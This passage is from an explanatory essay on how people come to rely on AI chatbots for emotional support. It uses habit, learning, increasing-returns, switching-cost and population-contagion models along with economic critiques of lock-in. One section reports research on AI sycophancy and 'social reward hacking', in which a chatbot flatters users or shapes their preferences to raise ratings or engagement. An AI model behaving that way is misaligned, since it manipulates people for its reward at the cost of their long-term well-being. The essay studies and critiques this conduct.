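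The model has had mixed success. *A neural autopilot theory of habit* (Camerer, Xin and Zhao, 2023) fitted it to purchases of canned tuna and to posts on the Chinese social media site Weibo. It had an advantage over a simpler model that only links present choices to past ones, but the support was stronger for tuna than for Weibo. Confiding in a chatbot is presumably more like posting on Weibo. Pakes (2023), commenting on the tuna research, noted that the model is closely related to rational inattention, the idea that people ignore alternatives because comparing them takes effort. That makes autopilot a sensible way to buy tuna, but it is harder to defend as a way to choose a confidant, where a mistake matters much more.

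The accounts make different predictions about a regular user whose chatbot gets worse or whose friends become easier to reach.

| How she chooses | Her chatbot gets worse | Her friends become easier to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Works out consequences | Leaves as soon as she hears about it | Calls them more as soon as she hears about it |
| Uses stored values | Leaves after several disappointing conversations | No change until she happens to talk to them and it goes well |
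| Repeats what she has done | Carries on, at least for a while | No change until she makes a point of calling them |
| Is on autopilot | Reconsiders after a sudden drop but not after a slow decline | No change until something surprises her |

Suppose a user's stored value for the chatbot is 0.8, she expects 0.5 from a friend, and the chatbot suddenly becomes worth 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.2, it takes five bad conversations to bring her stored value for the chatbot below 0.5.

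When a person uses a chatbot out of habit, whether she reconsiders depends more on how fast it gets worse than on how much. Suppose her learning rate is 0.5, her doubt is an average that gives half its weight to the latest prediction error, and she reconsiders when her doubt passes 0.1. If the chatbot's quality falls from 0.8 to 0.55 overnight, her doubt jumps to 0.125 and she reconsiders. If its quality falls by 0.02 with each conversation, her expectations fall too, so her prediction errors never exceed 0.04 and she is still using it without reconsidering when its quality reaches 0.4.

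None of the three habit accounts predicts that people will respond much when friends become easier to reach, though Pakes suggested that people may start comparing options again when a competing one changes noticeably. A friend moving in next door might prompt this, but a friend becoming less busy probably wouldn't.

### The hot stove effect

People mostly learn about the options they try, so they tend to discover when they have overrated an option but stay wrong about options they underrate and avoid. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) argues that the effect makes learners look risk-averse and resistant to change even if they have no such traits.

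Suppose confiding in a chatbot always gives the woman 0.5. Confiding in a friend gives her 1 with probability 0.6, and 0 the rest of the time, when the friend is distracted or tactless. Confiding in a friend is therefore better on average, at 0.6. She starts out expecting 0.55 from each, has a learning rate of 0.5, and always picks whichever she currently values more.

Each time she uses the chatbot, her estimate of it moves halfway toward 0.5, from 0.55 to 0.525 and so on, but never falls below 0.5. A bad encounter with a friend halves her estimate of friends, which is always less than 1, so it drops below 0.5. One bad encounter therefore puts friends below the chatbot, even after a long run of good ones, and she never goes back to find out that she was unlucky. She is certain to have a bad encounter sooner or later, on average on the second or third try.

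Now suppose that on one occasion in ten, at random, she picks the option she thinks is worse. Once her estimate of the chatbot has settled at 0.5, she prefers friends if her last encounter with one was good and the chatbot if it was bad. While she prefers friends, the chance that she goes to one and has a bad time is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. While she prefers the chatbot, the chance that she goes to a friend anyway and has a good time is only 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. She is therefore six times as likely to switch away from friends as to switch back, and prefers the chatbot six-sevenths of the time. She takes about 21% of her troubles to friends, or 36% if she explores on one occasion in five. Exploring keeps her from relying entirely on AI, but she still takes far fewer of her troubles to friends than she should, because she gives so much weight to the latest encounter.

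A longer memory helps more. Suppose she knows the chatbot gives her 0.5, never explores, and judges friends by the average of all her encounters with them, counting the initial 0.55 as one. She then gives up on friends only if her bad encounters ever outnumber her good ones. The chance of that is 0.4/0.6, or two in three, and otherwise she stays with friends permanently. Denrell and March argue more generally that slower learning protects people from rejecting good options too early but also makes them stick with bad options for longer.

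The two versions differ in whether history matters. If she learns fast and never explores, she ends up with the chatbot whatever happens early on. If she has a long memory, where she ends up depends on early luck. Two women with equally good friends can live quite differently because one of them had an awkward phone call in the first week. This is lock-in in the full sense, since the unlucky woman stays with something that serves her worse than the alternative.

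Real people seldom drop their friends completely, but the bias doesn't require that. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that it remains when people keep choosing the option they think is worse, but less often. Contact that doesn't depend on their opinion corrects it. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* applies the same reasoning to impressions of people, and finds that bad first impressions are more likely to change in those who are frequently exposed to others. For example, a woman who thinks her family is tactless will discover that they aren't always so if she eats dinner with them every night, but she may not if she lives alone and has to arrange every meeting.

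The effect also keeps people away from AI, since Denrell and March found that learning is biased against new options as well as risky ones. Someone who tried a clumsy chatbot in 2022 and gave up on it may still think chatbots are useless. If she later gets some sympathy from an AI while drafting an email, she has tried AI again without choosing to, and this can correct her mistake. If she then goes back for more, she has learned something true about AI.

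Experiments on the hot stove effect have had mixed results. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert had people choose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one whose prospects changed over time. The typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. People were more likely to take a risk just after losing on one than just after a safe choice, so they were much more persistent than the woman in the example. Friends' moods and availability also change over time, which gives people a reason to try them again.

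### Wanting without liking

The accounts so far treat reward as one thing. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argued in the 1990s that it has at least two parts, which they called liking (the pleasure an experience gives) and wanting (the drive to seek it again). Dopamine matters mainly for wanting. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and starve unless someone feeds them, but they still show signs of pleasure when they taste sugar. Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive to the drug and to anything associated with it. An addict can then crave a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less.

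Applied to AI, this would mean that feeling upset, or just seeing the app's icon, triggers a stronger urge to use the app each month, even as the conversations become less comforting. Acting from repetition is different because a user might open the app without feeling any urge. The learning rule at the start also differs, since it predicts that a user's interest will fall after a few disappointing conversations. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure wanting and liking separately, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did in their trials of friendly AI.

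A gap between wanting and liking would by itself be weak evidence of addiction. People go to the dentist without enjoying it, and a woman might keep consulting a chatbot she no longer finds pleasant because its advice is good. The theory is also based on drugs that act directly on the dopamine system. The claim that sympathetic text can make that system more sensitive over time is much more speculative.

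### Training in both directions

Companies change chatbots to suit their users, whereas the lever in a rat experiment stays the same. They ask people to rate replies and train the AI to produce replies that get high ratings. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues point out that this can make an AI sycophantic, so that it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. A reply that earns a good rating also makes the user feel understood for a moment, which reinforces her habit of using the AI.

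Both kinds of learning depend on how the reply feels at the time, not on whether she made up with her sister. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues call one possible result "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a person's preferences in ways that raise its ratings or lengthen the conversation but harm the person's long-term well-being. They think it may be most worrying when nobody intends it.

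A user learns from every reply, while a company typically trains its AI on feedback from many people and releases a new version months later, so the AI is mostly not learning from that user in particular. Features that store past conversations do adapt the AI's replies to the user. Developers also try to train flattery out of their models, with varying success. Even a chatbot that never flatters could be habit-forming, because on the neural autopilot account it only has to be predictable.

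### Cues and harm

Habits may not lead to lasting reliance, because they depend on surroundings. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that a habit is an association in memory between a context and a response, and that the context brings the response to mind whatever the person's goals. If so, a habit should weaken when the person's context changes, for instance when they move house or start a new job.

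How well this applies to chatbots depends on the cue. In *Investigating Drivers of Repeated Behaviors in Field Data*, Buyalskaya (2021) used machine learning to find which circumstances predicted when each of 30,110 gym members went to the gym and when each of 3,124 hospital staff washed their hands. The cues differed from person to person, and no fixed number of repetitions made a habit. If a woman's cue for using a chatbot is the laptop on her desk at work, a new job may end the habit. If the cue is her phone, it goes with her wherever she moves. And if the cue is feeling lonely at night, moving to a city where she knows nobody will make it more frequent.

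Showing that a behavior is habitual does not show that it is harmful. Hospitals, for example, want staff to wash their hands out of habit. Similarly, a woman who opens a chatbot whenever she is upset might still choose to do so if she thought about it.

Researchers could check whether her habit and her considered preferences differ by adapting the test they use on rats. A rat that has just eaten doesn't need the food from the lever, and a person who has just talked a problem through with a close friend has less need to discuss it with a chatbot. Researchers could randomly assign some regular users to have such a talk early in the evening, then compare how much the two groups confide in AI later that night. If the talk made no difference, that would be evidence of habit, but it wouldn't show whether the users would have been better off doing something else.

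## The increasing returns view of reliance

A person can come to rely on AI because her own repeated use, or other people's, has made it the better choice, and not because she craves it or uses it automatically. Economists say that an option like this has increasing returns. For example, neither side of the road is better in itself, but once most drivers keep right, it would be foolish to keep left.

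### How chance can pick the winner

The economist Brian Arthur worked out the standard model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Each person picks whichever is worth more to her at that moment and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it.

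Suppose A and B are two new chatbots, and each earlier user adds 0.1 to a chatbot's value.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 10 + 0.1 × number of A users | 9 + 0.1 × number of B users |
| People who prefer B | 7 + 0.1 × number of A users | 10 + 0.1 × number of B users |

At first, everyone follows her own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. If B ever gets 10 users ahead, its extra users are worth 1, which cancels the first group's preference for A. If people choose the more popular chatbot when the two are worth the same, everyone picks B from that point on, and its lead keeps growing. The same happens for A if it ever gets 30 users ahead.

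One of the chatbots will eventually reach its target, on average after 300 people have chosen. B gets there first three-quarters of the time. B is also better for the population as a whole, because its average value if everyone used it would be 9.5 plus the gain from popularity, compared with 8.5 plus the same gain for A. So a quarter of the time people end up with the worse chatbot, even though each of them made the best choice available when they arrived. Someone who knew everyone's tastes, but not the order in which they would arrive, could not predict which chatbot would win.

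The outcome also becomes harder to reverse over time. Just after A has won, a tiny discount on B would bring back the people who prefer B. After another 100 people have arrived, A is 130 users ahead and worth 10 more than B even to those who prefer B, so the discount would have to be more than 10.

Lock-in doesn't happen if popularity doesn't affect how good a technology is, because each group keeps choosing the technology it prefers and the market splits evenly. If popularity makes a technology worse, as when power companies run out of good sites for dams, newcomers choose whichever is behind, and the effects of early accidents fade. According to *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), two technologies can also share the market if their gains from popularity eventually level off, but lock-in can get worse when people try to predict what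 later adopters will choose.

### Keyboards and switching costs

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to keep his typewriter's metal bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that didn't need the arrangement were already appearing. But in the late 1880s typists began to learn touch typing, which was designed for QWERTY. Businesses then wanted the keyboard typists knew, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Retraining was expensive, so by the mid-1890s QWERTY had won. Other economists dispute that any of its rivals was much better.

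Changing keyboards was hard for typists but not for typewriter companies. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. A typist could then change brands without retraining, which gave her even less reason to change keyboards.

Retraining was the typist's switching cost. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains how companies can profit from such costs. Suppose a woman expects to use a chatbot for a year, and moving to another one would take her $30 worth of effort, mostly in explaining herself again. Her current company can charge her up to $2.50 a month more than an equally good competitor without losing her. Companies therefore attract new customers with low prices and raise the prices later. In the simplest models, the early discounts exactly equal what she later overpays. Klemperer thinks customers usually do worse,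 though he says there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

Switching costs can keep customers from leaving a company without keeping the company dominant. A company with many captive customers gains more from charging them high prices than from winning new ones, so smaller competitors can undercut it and grow. Whole markets get stuck more easily when there are network effects, meaning that a product, such as a telephone, is worth more to each user when others use it too. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) treats switching costs and network effects together because both tie people to early choices when products are incompatible. Chatbots may have strong switching costs but not network effects, since a chatbot can comfort a woman equally well whether or not her friends use it.

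### One person's history

Arthur's model can also describe one person, if the arrivals are her troubles and the options are a chatbot and her friends. Half her troubles suit the chatbot slightly better, perhaps because it is late or she is embarrassed, and the other half suit her friends much better. Each conversation makes whichever she chose a little more useful next time. She learns which kinds of questions the chatbot answers helpfully, it stores facts about her job and her sister, and she can reread their earlier conversations. Her friends also learn the background to her problems when she talks to them.

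With the numbers in the table, there is a one in four chance that she ends up taking everything to the chatbot, although friends would serve her better overall. Unlike the woman in the hot stove example, she correctly judges how good each option is. Her mistake is to judge each trouble separately and ignore how today's choice will improve one confidant or the other. A planner like Becker and Murphy's would take that into account.

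This result depends on history adding value forever. If it stops adding value after 20 conversations with the same confidant, the chatbot can gain at most 2 from its history, which is too little to offset the friends' advantage of 3 in the troubles that suit them. She could still end up relying only on her friends, but only if they got 10 conversations ahead before the chatbot had its eleventh, which has about a 7% chance of happening. Otherwise she goes on using both.

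A chatbot may well reach this limit quickly. Once it knows who the people in her life are, another hundred conversations probably add little. In experiments, giving a chatbot memory has done little to increase people's attachment to it. Friendships can deepen for decades, but they also fade when people neglect them, which Arthur's model leaves out. Her chat history from two years ago is still complete, but a friend she hasn't called since then has missed a lot.

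On the increasing returns view, a person relies on her chatbot because of what it has stored about her, so deleting its memory should make her use it less right away. On the habit accounts, she relies on it because she has repeated the behavior many times, so deleting the memory should make little difference until the replies disappoint her.

### Moving between products

It has become much easier to take this history from one company to another. In March 2026, *Make the switch* (Google, 2026) announced tools for bringing memories and past conversations from other AI apps into Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to export a full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it, which can take up to a day. Claude has a quicker method, which Engadget describes in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*.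 The user pastes a request from Claude into ChatGPT, which summarizes what it has stored about her, and she pastes the summary into Claude. Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* describes this as surprisingly simple. MemoryPlugin, a paid service, gives more than 20 AI tools one shared memory.

If these tools cut the cost of moving from $30 to $5, her company can overcharge her by only about 40 cents a month. Klemperer's theory also helps explain who built these tools. Large companies often prefer incompatible products, because customers then lose something by leaving, while smaller competitors gain from compatibility. ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot, and Google and Anthropic are trying to win over its users. ChatGPT lets its users export their data, though, so OpenAI hasn't used every means of keeping them.

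A summary doesn't transfer everything. Claude may learn from it that a user quarreled with her sister but still not reply in the tone she is used to. This probably matters most to people who have become attached to a particular character. It matters less to the many people who already use several assistants, since they have done most of the work of getting used to a second one.

These tools weaken lock-in to one product, but they may strengthen lock-in to AI as a category, much as typists who could switch typewriter brands had less reason to give up QWERTY. Before these tools existed, a woman who confided in a chatbot and was annoyed by a price rise would have had to start from scratch with any replacement, whether a chatbot or a person. Now she can bring another chatbot up to date in a minute, but catching up with an old friend still takes as long as before.

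### Other people's use

People also adopt technology because others have. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, measured this among parents of teenagers. In their main experiment, 993 American parents stated how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Each parent gave four amounts, for cases where 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Some could receive the subscription or a cash bonus depending on their answers, under a procedure that made honesty their best strategy.

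Parents offered $1.83 more for AI for each additional 10 percentage points of use by other teenagers. Going from 20% to 80% therefore added about $11, an increase of more than 60%. A random half of the parents were also told about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a test of quantitative reasoning. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but offered just as much for AI as the others did. Of the parents told about the experiment, 57% wished that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

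The evidence mostly suggests that parents did not take other people's use as a sign that AI is good. In a follow-up experiment, parents who heard that 80% of teenagers used AI rated its quality about the same as those who heard 40%. Another possible explanation is fear of falling behind. Among parents who wanted a ban but let their child use AI, the most common type of reason, given by about 20%, was that children who don't use it would be left behind.

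Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would prefer that nobody used AI, but each parent does better by allowing it whatever the others do. One of their smaller surveys, of 200 parents, suggests something closer to a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Most of these parents said they wouldn't let their child use AI if other children didn't. Among such parents, either universal use or no use could last. In a prisoner's dilemma, a ban has to be permanent, but these parents would keep their children off AI without one if everybody had stopped at the same time.

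Only about half of the parents in these experiments understood the bidding rules well enough to continue, and seeing the four cases side by side may have encouraged them to give four different answers. The bigger difficulty is that students compete over schoolwork but not over comfort. A girl may get a worse grade than classmates who write better essays with AI, but their confiding in chatbots doesn't put her behind. It could make confiding in a chatbot less embarrassing for her, or leave her friends less interested in talking, but the experiments tested neither effect.

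### From email to everything else

A habit can also spread from tasks where AI helps to tasks where it does harm. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models this mathematically, without data. In the model, pairs of people produce something together and share the benefit equally. Each can do her half herself, have AI do it or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort, but the quality of AI declines as more people use it, because companies train new models on text that earlier models wrote.

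Some tasks, called "busy-work", are so tedious that nobody would do them without AI. Others, called "poetry", are worth doing by hand, and AI makes people worse off on these tasks. So many people use it to save effort that the quality of its work falls, and everyone loses more than they save in effort. The table gives the average payoff per person, using the values from Baumann and colleagues' main illustration and assuming that people spend a quarter of their time on busy-work.

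| How people work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a method for each task separately | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Use the same method for everything | 1.80 | 1.47 |

When people choose separately for each task, 40% use AI for poetry, and the gain on busy-work outweighs the loss on poetry. When habit makes them use one method for everything, two thirds use AI for poetry as well, and everyone would be better off if AI did not exist. Part of the difference arises because, without AI, people in the habit of working by hand also do the busy-work, which benefits their partners.

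The woman with the tense email fits this pattern if drafting the email is the busy-work and dealing with the feelings behind it is the poetry. But the harm in the model comes from AI getting worse as people use it more. So far chatbots have improved as their use has spread, and there is no obvious reason why one person's private conversations should make another's less comforting. The more general point, that judging AI one task at a time can be misleading, still applies. A study of email drafting could find only benefits and miss that this was also how people began confiding in AI. Baumann and colleagues assume that habits spread between tasks in this way, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly they do.

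### A trap for a whole population

*Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* (Wang, 2026) combines the influence of other users with the loss of human support. Weinan Wang, a mathematician at the University of Oklahoma, adapted equations that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. The population has three groups. A share e uses AI casually for advice or comfort, a share a depends on it, and the remaining share, h = 1 − e − a, relies mainly on people. Relational capital, R, here belongs to the population as a whole and runs from 0 to 1. The three change over time as follows:

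Change in e = [β₀ + β₁(1 − R)] × (e + a) × h − (κ + δ) × e

Change in a = κ × e − (γ₀ + γ₁R) × a

Change in R = ρ × h × (1 − R) − σ × (a + θe) × R

In the first equation, people who rely on others start using AI through contact with its users, and do so faster when human support is weak. Casual users can then give up AI or become dependent on it. In the second, dependent users recover faster when human support is strong. In the third, people who rely on one another rebuild relational capital, and AI users reduce it.

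| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Rate at which AI use spreads when human support is strong | 0.25 |
| β₁ | Extra spread when human support is weak | 0.7 |
| κ | Rate at which casual users become dependent | 0.3 |
| δ | Rate at which casual users give up AI | 0.2 |
| γ₀ | Rate at which dependent users recover without human support | 0.1 |
| γ₁ | Extra recovery when human support is strong | 0.5 |
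| ρ | Rate at which relational capital recovers | 1 |
| σ | Rate at which dependent users wear it down | 2 |
| θ | Wear from a casual user, relative to a dependent one | 0.25 |

The values are illustrative. Wang has not fitted the model to data, and a "period" could be a month or a year.

### When a few users become many

The first question is whether AI use spreads when it is rare and human support is strong. As with a disease, the answer depends on how many new users each user brings in before stopping. A new user is casual for 1/(κ + δ) = 2 periods on average. She has a 60% chance of then becoming dependent, which lasts 1/(γ₀ + γ₁), or about 1.67 periods. Altogether she spends an average of 3 periods using AI and brings in 0.25 new users in each. The invasion number is therefore

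β₀ × [1/(κ + δ) + κ/((κ + δ)(γ₀ + γ₁))] = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

Each user leads fewer than one other person, on average, to start using AI, so a small amount of AI use dies out. If human support had collapsed (R = 0), use would spread at a rate of 0.95 and dependence would last 10 periods. By the same calculation, each user would then lead 7.6 others to start. This number rises above 1 when R falls below about 0.90.

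So a small group of users disappears if R stays high, but a larger one could pull R down far enough to keep itself going. To check, we can look for levels of e, a and R at which nothing changes. There are three:

| | Casual (e) | Dependent (a) | Relying on people (h) | Relational capital (R) | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Returns |
| Tipping point | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.81 | Moves away |
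| Trap | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.18 | Returns |

In the trap, about three quarters of people rely on AI and relational capital is below a fifth of its maximum. If 10% of people take up casual use at once while human support is intact, use dies out, but if 30% do, the population ends up in the trap. This threshold is the population version of the tipping curve in the model of one person's habit stock.

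Wang also says that a large shock to human relationships could tip a population into relying on AI. With these values, the shock alone is not enough. If relational capital suddenly falls to 0.2 while 5% of people are casual users, it recovers before AI use builds up. For the population to tip, there must already be many users, or human support must stay weak for longer.

### Why the trap is hard to leave

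In a simpler model of spread, heavy use would appear only once the invasion number passed 1, and would shrink away again as soon as the number fell back below 1. Here the trap already exists while the number is below 1. Mathematicians call this a backward bifurcation. Wang derives a test for it. Write K for κ + δ, G for γ₀ + γ₁ and n for G + κ. The bifurcation is backward if

B = (σ/ρ)(θG + κ)(β₁n² + γ₁κK) − KGn²

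is positive. The first part is larger when AI users wear down relational capital quickly compared with how fast it recovers, and when weak human support does more to increase AI use or prolong dependence. The second part is larger when people leave AI quickly. In the example, B is 0.578 − 0.243, or about 0.33, so the test confirms that the bifurcation is backward.

The trap is therefore easier to prevent than to escape. Suppose AI use starts to spread more easily, and β₀ rises slowly from 0.25. Little changes until β₀ passes 0.33, when the invasion number reaches 1 and the population moves into the trap. Returning β₀ to 0.25 doesn't get the population out; with the other values unchanged, β₀ would have to fall below about 0.13.

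Wang proves that a population always recovers, however bad things get, if the invasion number is below 1 even when R is 0. This condition is stricter than it needs to be. In the example, the number would still be 2 if β₁ were zero, but the trap disappears once β₁ is below about 0.49. Wang associates β₁ with AI sycophancy, which would make chatbots especially attractive to people without much human support. If that is right, making chatbots less flattering could remove the trap without reducing ordinary use among people with plenty of friends.

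### Groups that influence each other

So far everyone has been equally likely to meet everyone else. Wang also divides the population into groups, such as classrooms, workplaces or online communities, and lets AI use in one group encourage it in others. Let η be the strength of this influence and A a table of how strongly each pair of groups is connected. The invasion number becomes

[β₀ + η × ϱ(A)] × 3

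in the example, where ϱ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the table. If every group has the same total connection to the others, ϱ(A) is simply that total. The number passes 1 when η × ϱ(A) is above 0.083. If each group has four neighbors with a connection of 1 to each, an η of just over 0.02 is enough. A small amount of AI use would die out in any one of these groups if it were isolated, but it spreads through all of them together.

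Wang illustrates this with 30 groups in two clusters joined by only three weak links, using somewhat different values. Without influence between groups, the invasion number is 0.85 and a small amount of use in one group disappears. With influence, the invasion number is 1.13, the weak links are enough for use to spread from one cluster to the other, and all 30 groups end up close to the trap.

### What the model assumes

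In Wang's equations, people start using AI only through contact with other users, so if nobody uses it, nobody ever will. But the woman with the email began confiding in a chatbot because it was already open on her screen, and people who start that way would keep some use going even where the invasion number is below 1. The equations also treat everyone in a group as alike, so they cannot represent a few people with no friends becoming dependent while the rest stay as they are, and the averages would hide the people most at risk.

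The most important assumption is that AI use wears down human support, because this creates the trap. If σ were zero, relational capital would recover fully and AI use would die out from any starting point. The trap also vanishes if σ is lowered from 2 to below about 1.36, with the other values in the example unchanged. If confiding in AI helps people talk to their friends, as some users say, then the third equation needs a term that increases relational capital. Wang suggests following the same people over time and measuring their AI use, loneliness and satisfaction with human company, which would show whether σ is large, small or negative.

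## The view that there is little lock-in

The woman with the email may go back to her chatbot simply because it helps. Skeptics about lock-in accept that many people use AI for comfort and that some use it a lot. They think this use reflects what these people are like and what other support they have, and would change if their circumstances did.

### Who chooses AI in the first place

Lonely or anxious people may turn to chatbots more than others do, and this selection can look like state dependence, in which past use itself makes later use more likely. The economist James Heckman studied the same problem in employment, where people who worked in the past are more likely to work now. His *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) distinguished true state dependence from the "spurious" kind, which results from differences between people.

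Heckman explained the difference with urns. Imagine that each person has an urn of red and black balls. Whenever something upsets her, she draws a ball and puts it back, and she confides in a chatbot if it is red. Suppose the share of red balls varies evenly from 0 to 100% across 100 people and never changes. About 50 of them use the chatbot the first time. Most of those 50 have a high share of red balls, so about 33 use it the second time too. The chance of using it is 50% at first, 67% after one use, 75% after two and 80% after three. These rising percentages could be mistaken for a growing habit, even though using the chatbot hasn't changed anybody.

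Now suppose everyone starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each time they draw a ball they put it back with another of the same color. Each use now makes the next more likely, and the chances of use after zero, one, two and three uses in a row are again 50%, 67%, 75% and 80%. Every possible sequence of choices is as likely in this population as in the other, so a researcher could never tell the two apart just by watching people choose, but could do so by randomly assigning the first choice.

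| What has happened so far | Chance of using the chatbot next, if people only differ | Chance of using the chatbot next, if each choice changes people |
|---|---|---|
| She chose the chatbot once | 67% | 67% |
| She chose something else once | 33% | 33% |
| A researcher assigned her to use the chatbot once | 50% | 67% |
| A researcher assigned her to do something else once | 50% | 33% |

In other cases, observing people's choices can show whether past use affects later use. In Heckman's version of the changing urn, drawing a red ball adds red balls, but drawing a black one adds nothing. Suppose red stands for using the chatbot, a person starts with one ball of each color, and each red draw adds one red ball. The chance that she uses the chatbot first and something else second is 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%. The chance of the reverse order is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. If her urn never changed, the two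 orders would be equally likely. Researchers who recorded the same people's choices over many occasions could look for this difference. They would have to compare each person with herself because, as Heckman warned, lumping different people together overstates the effect of past experience.

Records can still mislead when people's circumstances change. A woman going through a divorce might confide in a chatbot all winter and stop in the spring. Her use in December would predict her use in January better than her use in June, as it would if she had a fading habit, but the divorce explains the whole pattern. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) has this problem even though it followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. It can show whether loneliness or AI use tends to come first, but something else may have caused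 both.

Heckman concluded that selection was only part of the explanation. Among married women past their childbearing years, he found that having worked before made working now more likely, even after he allowed for lasting and changing differences between women. The effect was weak among younger wives. Methods that handled the differences between women badly greatly overstated the effect of past work.

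The evidence that lonely people select themselves into heavy chatbot use is mixed. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* found that lonelier people and those more anxious about rejection were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans. But they did not use chatbots more often or get more comfort from them, while younger people used them more often and got more comfort. So selection probably matters, but loneliness may be a smaller part of it than skeptics of lock-in often assume.

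### When staying is a mistake

Even if using AI changes people's later choices, it may not leave them worse off. In the 1990s, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. First-degree path dependence does no harm, as when someone parts her hair on the left one day and then does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, a choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people make a "remediable" error, meaning that they know of a better option whose benefits exceed the cost of reaching it but do not take it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only remediable errors show that markets have failed, and that convincing examples are rare.

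One common example of lock-in is the victory of VHS videotape over Sony's Betamax, which many people remember as the better format. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. VHS used a larger cassette, which held more tape, so it could always offer a better combination of picture quality and playing time. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, it advertised four hours of recording for $1,000. Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months. On this account, Betamax lost its early lead because buyers preferred VHS.

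The QWERTY keyboard is a harder case for the skeptics, because it became the standard and has remained so. Whether people are worse off with it depends mostly on how it compares with the keyboard August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David repeated a claim from US Navy trials that typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in 1990. Dvorak appears to have run the Navy trials, and when Earle Strong retrained ten government typists in 1956, they needed more than 25 days to get back to their old speed. If the Dvorak keyboard is only slightly better, or no better, typists have good reason to stay with QWERTY.

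Liebowitz and Margolis also questioned how Arthur's model produces bad outcomes. In one example from the model, the first person to choose technology A gets a payoff of 10 and the first to choose B gets 4, but B is better once more than 30 people use it. If nobody knows this, choosing A is unlucky but not an error anyone could have avoided. If people know it, and everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, they can all choose B from the start. A company that owned B could also subsidize early users to get it started and recover the money later.

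The argument about foresight is weaker than it looks, because people can all know that B would be better and still choose A. If everyone expects everyone else to choose A, a person who chooses B alone gets only 4. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that coordination problems like this can produce remediable errors. The parents who told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would keep their children off AI if other children didn't use it may face such a problem.

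David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that path dependence is a claim about how history shapes outcomes, and that whether an outcome is wasteful is a separate question. This is a fair defense of the concept, but in making it he concedes that showing path dependence does not show harm. In his 1985 paper, however, David had said that the typewriter industry settled on the "wrong system", a claim that needs evidence that another system was better.

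The claim that there is no remediable error also risks becoming impossible to disprove, because Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of arranging a change among the costs of switching. If people never make a change that seems worthwhile, a skeptic can always conclude that arranging it must have cost too much. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the cost of changing separately, for example by seeing what people do when someone else pays it.

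### A better alternative at 3 a.m.

Suppose the woman is upset ten times a month, four of them in the middle of the night, when no friend would answer. A friend might comfort her better than a chatbot, but on those nights her choice is between the chatbot, a helpline and lying awake. If the chatbot is the best of these, using it is no mistake. Skeptics would say that any case for harmful lock-in has to rest on the other six occasions.

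The answer could change if we look at years instead of nights. It takes a long time to grow close enough to a friend to wake them at 3 a.m., and the chatbot may have made doing so seem less urgent. Suppose she has let her friendships lapse, and reviving them would take 30 units of effort and embarrassment and make her better off by 2 units a month. She would break even after 15 months. If she plans to move away in a year, she is right to stay with the chatbot, even if she regrets having drifted into relying on it. If she expects to stay for five years, she would gain 120 units in return for the 30, so not calling her friends is a remediable error, provided she knows these figures. She may not know them, because she can't find out how awkward the calls would be if she avoids making them.

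The claim that markets correct such errors also applies poorly to friendship. A company that owns a good product can give it away at first and profit later, and AI companies do offer free chatbots. Nobody owns a person's friendships, so nobody has a similar reason to pay her to call her sister. She has a reason to call anyway because she would get much of the benefit, but part of it would go to her sister. Competition may therefore keep people from getting stuck with a bad chatbot, but not from relying too much on chatbots in general.

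### Attachment and addiction

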